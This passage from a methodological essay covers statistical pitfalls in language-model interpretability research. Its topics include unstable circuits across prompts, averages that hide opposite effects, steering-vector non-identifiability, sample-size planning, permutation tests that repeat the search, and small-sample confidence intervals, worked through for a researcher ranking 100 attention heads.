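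A circuit found on one prompt can make the wrong answer more likely than the right one on another. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for one pair of prompts had 712 and 754 edges and a Jaccard index of 0.13, so they shared few edges. On the second prompt, the full model gave the correct verb form a probability 0.120 higher than the wrong one. This difference was 0.072 with the second prompt's own circuit and −0.224 with the first prompt's circuit. This is one example and doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

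Wu and colleagues conclude that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible, because people can phrase a task in an unlimited number of ways. But the circuits for the 30 templates in their subject-verb dataset formed only two clearly separate groups. If new templates mostly fall into existing groups, a few circuits could cover most of a task. Testing this would require adding more templates and counting how often a new group appears.

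Méloux and colleagues probably found a higher mean index, 0.80 for paraphrased prompts, mainly because they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits from single prompts. Suppose half of a dataset's prompts use circuit A and the other half use circuit B, with no edges in common. The averaged circuit will have edges from both. Another dataset with the same mix will give nearly the same averaged circuit, so the index between the two datasets will be close to 1, even though the index between an A prompt and a B prompt is 0.

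The tests also used different materials. The clearest split between templates was in subject-verb agreement, a task the paraphrase test left out. The templates for that task vary in grammar, from "The [noun] next to the [nouns]" to "The [nouns] that the [noun]", and a paraphrase may change a sentence less than that. Circuit size may also matter. A circuit of 20 edges contains only the strongest ones, and different templates may be more likely to share these than the weaker edges in a circuit of 700.

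The two results are therefore compatible, and they complicate the rule of thumb. If the researcher adds prompts with the same mix of templates, her average circuit will settle, but it may not describe how the model handles any one template. If the mix changes, the average circuit will change even when each template's own circuit is stable. She would learn more by finding a circuit for each template and comparing them, especially since extra prompts from the same few templates add little information.

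### Averages that hide opposite effects

The same problem arises with a single effect. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal forum post, describes how an intervention that works on one part of a dataset and does nothing on the rest still has a positive average effect overall. A researcher who looks only at the average may conclude that it works in general.

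The post gives two examples from its author's own research. In one, a sparse-autoencoder feature seemed important for indirect object identification when the author looked at all the prompts together, but it was active only in prompts where the repeated name comes first, as in "Bob and Alice went to the shop. Bob gave a book to".

The other example involved a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to a network's activity to change its behaviour. On a set of questions about gun rights, increasing the vector's strength smoothly raised the average probability of the intended answer, but the vector made that answer less likely on a significant fraction of the questions.

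The researcher's top head could easily behave like this. If its effects follow a normal distribution, an effect size of 0.56 means that removing the head improves the model's answers on about 29% of prompts. The effect size would also be 0.56 if the head's effect were the same size on every prompt but helpful on 74% and harmful on 26%.

In ablation work, when a head helps on some prompts and hurts on others, the differences are usually real rather than measurement noise, because ablating the same head on the same prompt twice should give the same result. With 2,000 prompts, a true average effect of 0.56 standard deviations would give a z-score of about 25, but the head would still be harmful on a quarter or more of the prompts. Adding data would make the estimate of the average more certain, but the average would not describe individual prompts any better.

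The forum post recommends reporting the variance alongside the mean. A histogram of the effects would be more useful, because the two patterns above have the same mean and variance. The post also warns against trying many different splits of the data to explain the variance.

How researchers combine prompts can hide errors too. Wu and colleagues discuss a common measure of how badly a circuit matches the full model, called unfaithfulness:

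unfaithfulness = |1 − change in output from the circuit / change in output from the full model|

Here the change in output is the difference between the outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts. When the full model's change is close to zero, dividing by it can produce huge values. One prompt had an unfaithfulness of 0.27 with a 31-edge circuit and around 80 with a larger circuit. A few such prompts can dominate the average, so Wu and colleagues prefer to add up the changes over all prompts and then divide the totals.

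Their solution avoids the extreme values, but it lets errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose the full model's changes on two prompts are 0.50 and 0.01, and the circuit's are 0.40 and 0.11. The unfaithfulness scores are 0.2 and 10, which average 5.1 and make the circuit look terrible. The totals are both 0.51, so their method gives an unfaithfulness of zero, even though the circuit is wrong by 0.10 on each prompt. Reporting the average size of the error, 0.10, would avoid both problems.

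Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) show in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* that averaging estimates across sentences can lose information about sparse-autoencoder features. They used SHAP to estimate how much each feature in GPT-2 small contributes to whether a film review seems positive or negative. They ablated features on 100 sentences and compared the measured effects with two sets of estimates, one made for each sentence and one averaged over 2,000 sentences.

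Among features active in a sentence, the averaged estimates were reasonable guides to how much a feature mattered, with rank correlations of 0.29 and 0.37 in two versions of the test. But they were misleading about the direction of the effect, with correlations of −0.31 and −0.44. The estimates for individual sentences did better on direction, but their correlations were still weak, at 0.14 and 0.09. A feature's average importance may therefore be fairly consistent while the direction of its effect depends on the sentence.

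### Steering vectors and feature rankings

A researcher can usually compute a steering vector from a few dozen pairs of prompts, so the vector may depend on which prompts were chosen. Directly comparing vectors from different prompts may be misleading, because vectors that point in different directions can have similar effects.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, computed two steering vectors for each of five traits, such as formality and politeness, in a Llama model and a Qwen model. They wrote 50 pairs of contrasting prompts for each trait. The first vector was the average difference in the model's activity between the contrasting prompts, and the second was the direction in which the activity varied most.

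The cosine similarities between the two vectors in each pair ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, so some pairs pointed in partly opposite directions. Yet the resulting outputs differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations on automated measures of each trait. Venkatesh and Kurapath's explanation is that many directions in a network's activity barely affect its output, so adding one of them to a steering vector doesn't change what the vector does.

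Two vectors would also have similar effects if neither changed the trait much, so the comparison is convincing only where steering clearly works. If the explanation is right, a researcher who gets a different vector from each batch of prompts should test whether the vectors have the same effect on new prompts before concluding that the result is unstable.

Their data also include a small example of estimates changing as a sample grows. They added random directions to each steering vector and measured how much the outputs changed, first with 5 directions and then with 10. They report that the results converged, but for formality the mean difference rose from 0.052 to 0.151 in Qwen and fell from 0.120 to 0.059 in Llama. All the means with 10 directions were below 0.2, the limit they had set for a negligible effect, so their conclusion still holds, but the individual estimates had not stabilized.

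The number of features can matter as much as the number of prompts. Xie and Al-Moubayed compared features' estimated importance with their measured effects. In repeated random draws of 20 features, no correlation remained significant after correction. When they used all 116 features that passed their filters, some correlations remained significant, with rank correlations of 0.26 to 0.28.

A true correlation of 0.28 would reach significance in a single draw of 20 features only about a quarter of the time, compared with about 85% with 116 features. Someone who tested 20 features and found nothing could easily have missed a real relationship. Ten draws of 20 together should have been more likely to detect it than one, though, so sample size is probably not the whole explanation.

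A researcher's choice of which candidates to include can also change the answer. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three language models and ranked them both by how easily another model could describe their features and by how well those features worked for steering. The two rankings agreed weakly, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.298, which means that about 65% of pairs of autoencoders came in the same order in both.

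The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest autoencoders, which used about 50 features at a time, but −0.22 among those that used about 520. The exact values are uncertain because, with 15 autoencoders at each level, chance typically moves the coefficient by about 0.19. Still, the correlation mostly fell as autoencoders became less sparse. A researcher who started with the sparsest ones and then added the others would see a promising correlation weaken, much as the estimate for the head that helps with facts fell when she added arithmetic problems.

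## How can a small-sample result be tested with additional data?

A researcher who changes the prompts, the scoring method or the set of candidates can get a different circuit or ranking from the same model. If she makes those choices after seeing new results, she can usually find some version of the analysis in which her effect holds up. She can prevent this by making the choices first and then testing the effect on prompts that played no part in finding it. For the researcher with 100 heads, that means five steps:

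1. Write down the head, the measure and the claim.
2. State what result each hypothesis predicts.
3. Collect enough fresh prompts to tell the hypotheses apart.
4. Analyze the fresh prompts alone.
5. Only then combine them with the original 20, correcting for selection.

### Fixing the question before collecting data

Her claim might be that ablating this head lowers the logit difference on prompts of this kind. She should also write down the ablation method, where the prompts will come from, which prompts she will exclude, how many she will run and which test she will use.

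A second batch of prompts should be tested with the same ablation method as the first, because zero and mean ablation can give different effect sizes. Méloux and colleagues define a component's true importance as an average over both the prompts and the altered values that replace the component's output, so a second batch with a different method doesn't test the first result.

The researcher can test several top-ranked heads on additional data instead of just one. Suppose one of the 100 heads has a true effect of 0.56 and the rest have none. On 20 prompts, that head will rank first about half the time, but it will be in the top ten about 88% of the time. She could choose the top ten before collecting more data, then test each one at an error rate of 0.005 instead of 0.05.

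New prompts can also share sources with the prompts already tested. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems generated from templates at three levels of difficulty, all derived from the same 100 original questions. Qiu first split the templates into pilot and held-out sets within each level, so no template appeared in both. But 28 to 37 of the roughly 35 original questions in the pilot also had a template from another level in the held-out set.

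Splitting the data by original question fixed the leak. It barely changed the main results, but a researcher can't know that without doing the split. If the original 20 prompts came from four sentences, changing the names in those sentences doesn't produce fresh data.

### How many fresh prompts?

The sample size she needs depends on how large an effect she wants to detect. If she plans for her first estimate of 0.56, she will collect too few prompts, because that estimate is probably inflated. *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* (Altoè, Bertoldo and colleagues, 2020) advises against planning around a noisy estimate from a single pilot study and recommends using a plausible effect size based on earlier research or expert knowledge.

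Nobody has studied this head before, so she has little evidence about how large the effect is likely to be. Half the first estimate, 0.28, is a reasonable default. Altoè and colleagues cite a large replication project in psychology in which effects averaged 0.403 in the original studies and 0.197 in the replications. In the social science replications described earlier, effects were also about half their original size.

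Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two language models on the same questions. It also works for comparing one model with and without a head:

number of items = (z for the error rate + z for the power)² × variance of the differences / effect²

For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the first z is 1.96, and for 80% power, the second is 0.84. The variance is 1 in standard deviation units, so she needs (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.28², or about 100 prompts, which is five times her original set.

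With 100 prompts the standard error is 0.10, and she can write down what each hypothesis predicts before she runs anything.

| True effect | Range for 95% of fresh estimates, 100 prompts | Chance of a significant result, 100 prompts | Prompts needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 to 0.20 | 5% | – |
| 0.15 | −0.05 to 0.35 | 32% | 349 |
| 0.28 | 0.08 to 0.48 | 80% | 100 |
| 0.56 | 0.36 to 0.76 | over 99% | 25 |

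If she had trusted her first estimate, she would have run 25 prompts. A head with a true effect of 0.28 would then have reached significance only 29% of the time, so she would probably have dismissed it. Testing ten heads at the stricter significance threshold raises the number of prompts needed from 100 to about 170.

These figures are for independent prompts. With two prompts per template and a correlation of 0.3 between them, she would need 130 prompts from 65 templates.

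When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, a small mathematics model's score had a standard deviation of 2.65 percentage points from one draw to the next. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.24 points.

Qiu also tested whether a pilot could predict this loss of precision. Using data from 15 other questions, Qiu predicted that concentrating the problems on ten templates would multiply the standard deviation by 3.49, and the actual factor in the held-out data was 3.52. Both figures are medians over 20 ways of splitting the questions, and predictions from single splits were off by up to 16%. A pilot can therefore estimate fairly well how much templates differ, even though it estimates the size of an effect poorly. But Qiu's pilot had 160 problems, so the researcher's 20 prompts would give a much rougher estimate.

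### Three possible results

For 100 fresh prompts, the likelihood ratio between a true effect of 0.28 and no effect is

likelihood ratio = exp(28 × fresh estimate − 3.92)

The ratio is about 50 in favour of the real effect if the fresh estimate is exactly 0.28, and about 50 in favour of chance if it is exactly zero. The next table shows three results she might get. Its last two columns show what she would have reported if she had pooled all 120 prompts.

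| Fresh estimate | 95% interval | Likelihood ratio, 0.28 against 0 | Pooled estimate | Pooled z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.50 | 88 | 0.34 | 3.8 |
| 0.02 | −0.18 to 0.22 | 0.035 | 0.11 | 1.2 |
| 0.15 | −0.05 to 0.35 | 1.3 | 0.22 | 2.4 |

A fresh estimate of 0.30 supports the effect. It is significantly above zero (z = 3.0), and it is 88 times as likely if the true effect is 0.28 as if it is zero. It is also significantly below the original 0.56, so she should report an effect about half as large as she first thought.

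A fresh estimate of 0.02 counts against the effect. The interval excludes 0.28, and the data favour zero over 0.28 by about 29 to 1. They favour zero over 0.15 by only 2.3 to 1, so the head might still have an effect of that size. If she had written down beforehand that she didn't care about effects below 0.20, she could now drop the head, because the one-sided 95% upper bound is 0.18.

A fresh estimate of 0.15 is inconclusive because it lies almost halfway between the two predictions, which makes the ratio close to 1. Pooling is also most misleading in this case. The pooled z-score of 2.4 looks significant (p = 0.017), but the fresh prompts alone have a z-score of only 1.5, and luck in the first 20 prompts may account for the difference. If the head has no effect, the pooled z-score will exceed 1.96 about 15% of the time, compared with 2.5% for the fresh prompts alone.

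Results like this are fairly common, since the ratio has about a 27% chance of ending up between 1/10 and 10 whichever hypothesis is true. She should decide beforehand what she will do in that case. Adding a few prompts at a time until the result becomes significant would be optional stopping, but she could plan a second batch with a stricter cutoff or use a confidence sequence from the start.

### Adding the original prompts back

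The original 20 prompts still contain some information, and people usually combine them with the fresh ones to get a slightly more precise estimate. But if she would have looked only at heads with a z-score above 1.96, the first batch's likelihood ratio is only 1.1, as calculated earlier, instead of about 10.

If the fresh estimate is 0.30, the combined ratio is 88 × 1.1, or about 96. Given that the first batch had to pass the cutoff, the best-fitting effect for both batches is also about 0.30, while pooling without a correction gives 0.34. In this example the original prompts add almost nothing once she allows for selection.

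If the researcher chose the head because it ranked first, the cutoff it had to pass was the runner-up's score rather than 1.96. The closer the runner-up's score was to the head's, the less evidence the first batch provides. If she has a prior she trusts, she could instead combine all the data with a shrinkage estimator.

### Permutation tests that repeat the search

A permutation test can show whether the original result was surprising. The researcher rearranges the data in ways that would make no difference if there were no effect, and counts how often the rearranged data give a result at least as extreme as the real one.

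For an average effect across prompts, the appropriate rearrangement is a sign flip. If ablating a head has no systematic effect, a fall of 0.3 on some prompt was as likely as a rise of 0.3. *Evaluation of Second-Level Inference in fMRI Analysis* describes the procedure for brain scans, where researchers flip the signs of randomly chosen people's results. For the researcher's heads it would go as follows:

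1. Compute the z-score of all 100 heads on the real data and note the highest, 2.5.
2. Pick some of the 20 prompts at random and flip the sign of every head's effect on those prompts.
3. Recompute all 100 z-scores and record the highest, whichever head it belongs to.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.

*Excess Separability* (2026) uses the standard formula for the p-value:

p = (1 + number of rearrangements with a maximum at least as high as the real one) / (1 + number of rearrangements)

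The added ones count the real data as one of the possible arrangements, so the p-value can never be zero.

She must flip all the heads together on a given prompt, because heads often respond to the same prompts in similar ways and flipping each one separately would destroy that pattern. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a brain-imaging method, permutes whole images for the same reason. *Challenges in replay detection by TDLM in post-encoding resting state* flips each participant's entire curve and takes the highest score over all time lags.

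Recording the maximum corrects for the search across heads. At least one head passes a cutoff by chance exactly when the highest-scoring head passes it, so the distribution of maxima gives the right cutoff for all the heads at once. According to *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, this correction needs no assumptions beyond those of the permutation test itself.

If she flipped signs only for the head she had already chosen, without repeating the search, she would get a p-value of about 0.01 and might think she had a discovery. That test compares the best of 100 heads with the typical result of a single head. When she repeats the search for each set of sign flips, the p-value is about 0.67 if the heads are independent. For that p-value to reach 0.05, the top head's effect would need to be about 0.87 standard deviations.

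Testing only the chosen head is correct on the fresh prompts, because she chose it before she saw them.

The search includes every choice she made. If she tried both zero and mean ablation and kept the better result, step 3 should take the maximum over both. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) shows how accounting for such choices raises the p-value in a study of attention heads in Gemma 4 31B. Four heads that mattered under ablation all ranked among the top 38 of 192 heads on a measure of text copying. With that measure and cutoff fixed, the p-value was 0.0013. Allowing for the best of three cutoffs raised it to 0.0037, and allowing for three measures as well raised it to 0.0133.

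That result held up, and it shows that heads chosen by ablation tend to score highly on copying. But the test used the same four heads throughout, so it didn't check whether ablation had picked the right ones.

Some results are so extreme that searching through many features is unlikely to explain them. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), the largest difference in any feature's activity between two kinds of text was 31.55, while the largest differences in 200 random relabelings averaged 1.43. The study ranked a different feature first, and its difference of 11.87 was also far above the random maxima.

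### A permutation test that starts after selection

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) asked whether the geometry of a sparse autoencoder predicts how easy its features are to steer. For each feature, they found the smallest push that raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. They compared the size of that push with how crowded the feature was, meaning how closely its direction matched those of its 50 nearest neighbours.

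More crowded features tended to need smaller pushes, and the strongest correlation was −0.546, across 73 features in Gemma-2-9B. To test whether chance could explain this, Khan and colleagues randomly reassigned the geometric measurements among the features 1,000 times and recomputed the correlation each time. Only 5% of the shuffled correlations exceeded 0.197, so random pairing is a very poor explanation for −0.546.

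The shuffles don't account for how the features were selected. For this model, Khan and colleagues started with 16,384 features, kept the 300 whose activity best separated safety-related prompts from neutral text, and then dropped those that barely changed the model's output, which left 75. Filtering features by how much they change the output could itself create a link between geometry and steerability among those 75. Shuffling them would break that link, so the link would look like a real finding.

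A Llama model provides a partial check, because all 300 of its features passed the output filter. The correlation persisted but was weaker, at −0.27 or closer to zero.

The null distribution also applies to only one correlation at a time, while the study reports about 25 combinations of model, layer, autoencoder and measure. A simple correction is to multiply each p-value by 25. The strongest correlation, with a p-value of about 0.00001, is still clearly significant after this correction, but the correlations for the smaller Gemma model at layer 20 are not (p = 0.005 and 0.006 with the smaller autoencoder).

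### When a permutation test has too little to permute

If the researcher's 20 prompts are four sentences in five versions each, she has to flip the signs for all five versions of a sentence together. Four sentences allow only 2⁴ = 16 patterns of signs, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/16, or about 0.06, and even a very large effect could not be significant at the 0.05 level.

The test in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses separate data for choosing parts of the network and for evaluating them, and repeats the choice after swapping labels within matched pairs. Both datasets must contain at least eight distinct groups of pairs, not counting copies of the same pair. Otherwise, the result is recorded as untestable. Eight groups allow 256 patterns of label swaps.

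Sign flipping also assumes that effects would be symmetric around zero if the head did nothing. If a few prompts produce large falls and most produce small rises, the p-value can be misleading even when the average effect is zero.

### Intervals for very small evaluation sets

So far the researcher has measured a continuous quantity, the fall in the logit difference, but many evaluations record only whether each answer is right. With 20 pass-or-fail items, each item moves the score by 5 percentage points, and the usual formula for a confidence interval can be badly inaccurate.

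Miller recommends that formula, which relies on the central limit theorem. The theorem states that averages of many independent items approximately follow a normal curve. For a pass rate p on n items,

95% interval = p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If the model still answers 18 of 20 prompts correctly after the ablation, its pass rate is 90%, the standard error is 6.7 points, and the interval runs from 77% to 103%. If it answers all 20 correctly, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though 20 correct answers don't prove that the model never fails.

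Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both problems in results from a real benchmark of 20 questions. They recommend two alternatives. The Wilson interval works out which true pass rates would make the observed result reasonably likely. With z = 1.96, it is

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

For 18 out of 20, the centre is 83.6% and the half-width is 13.7 percentage points, so the interval runs from 70% to 97%. The second alternative, a Bayesian interval, starts by treating all pass rates as equally plausible, updates on the results and reports the middle 95% of the updated distribution. Here it gives the same interval to the nearest percentage point.

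| Result | Miller's formula | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 77% to 103% | 70% to 97% | 70% to 97% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 180 of 200 | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% | 85% to 93% |

If a model's true pass rate is 90%, Miller's interval from 20 items contains that rate about 88% of the time, and Wilson's about 96%. Bowyer and colleagues ran a broader simulation with true pass rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Even with 100 items, the standard 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The simulation somewhat favoured the Bayesian method, because the true pass rates were drawn from the distribution that the method assumes. When they repeated it with other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the standard ones.

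The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Miller assumes a large number of questions and says new evaluations should have at least 1,000. Bowyer and colleagues accept the standard formula for sets of thousands of questions, but decline to name a size at which it becomes safe. They argue that there is little reason to risk using the formula, since the alternatives are as easy to use and no worse on large sets.

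Miller and Bowyer and colleagues disagree about the bootstrap. Miller considers it unnecessary in simple cases, while Bowyer and colleagues found that on small test sets its intervals, like those from the standard formula, contain the true value less often than they should. For example, if a model answers all 20 questions correctly, every bootstrap sample also scores 100%, so the interval has zero width.

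Uncertainty is even harder to estimate in small sets when the questions are related. Miller adjusts the standard error for clusters of questions, but in Bowyer and colleagues' simulations even the adjusted intervals were too narrow when there was little data. With ten templates of ten problems each, Qiu found that ordinary intervals contained the true score about half the time. Resampling whole templates raised this to 85%, and widening the intervals using a pilot estimate, from outside the set, of how much templates differ brought it to at least 93%. The same widening was not enough when the score was whether any of 16 attempts succeeded.

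For the researcher's continuous measure, the usual small-sample correction replaces 1.96 with a slightly larger multiplier, which is 2.09 for 20 prompts. Her interval becomes 0.56 ± 0.47. Like all the intervals in this part, it assumes that she chose the head in advance.

### When there are no more prompts

Sometimes more items aren't available, for example because experts have to write each one. Running the same 20 prompts again is a poor substitute. Miller separates the uncertainty in a score that comes from the choice of questions from the uncertainty that comes from randomness in the model's answers, and repeated runs reduce only the latter. In an example where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, repeated runs can remove at most two-thirds of the variance.

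If the evaluation needs only a single-word answer, she can score the probability the model gives to the right answer instead of a pass or fail. This removes the same two-thirds of the variance at once, which is the same reduction she would get by tripling the number of questions. Her logit difference already has this advantage because it is the same on every run.

She can also split the data, choosing the head on ten prompts and testing it on the other ten. This removes the winner's curse, but the choice and the test are both less reliable because each uses only half the data. The table compares her options if one head has a true effect of 0.56 and the other 99 have none. It treats the standard deviation as known and counts only effects in the predicted direction.

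| Method | False positive rate if no head matters | Chance of finding and confirming the real head |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and test on the same 20 prompts, uncorrected | 92% | about 50% |
| Choose on 10 prompts, test on the other 10 | 2.5% | 11% |
| Use all 20 prompts, correct for 100 heads | 2.5% | 16% |
| Choose on 20 prompts, test on 100 fresh ones | 2.5% | about 50% |

Splitting the 20 prompts in half often misses the real head, which ranks first on the ten prompts used for selection only about a quarter of the time and, when it does, passes the test on the other ten only 42% of the time. Reusing all 20 prompts and correcting for the whole search detects effects better. But splitting gives an unbiased estimate of the effect's size, with a standard error of 0.32, while the estimate from all 20 prompts is inflated. The projack, which averages over many splits, reduces that bias without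 giving up half the data.

If she splits the prompts, she should put all those from one template on the same side. She should draw the split only once, because trying several and reporting the most favourable would be another search.

With 20 prompts and 100 heads, none of these methods is likely to establish whether the effect is real, so she should report the result as exploratory. Readers would need to know how many heads, ablation methods and measures she tried, the results for all 100 heads, and the p-value from the whole search. Méloux and colleagues also recommend routinely reporting how much results vary under the bootstrap, although the bootstrap overstates stability in a sample this small. She can describe the top head as the best candidate to test on a planned sample of about 100 new prompts.
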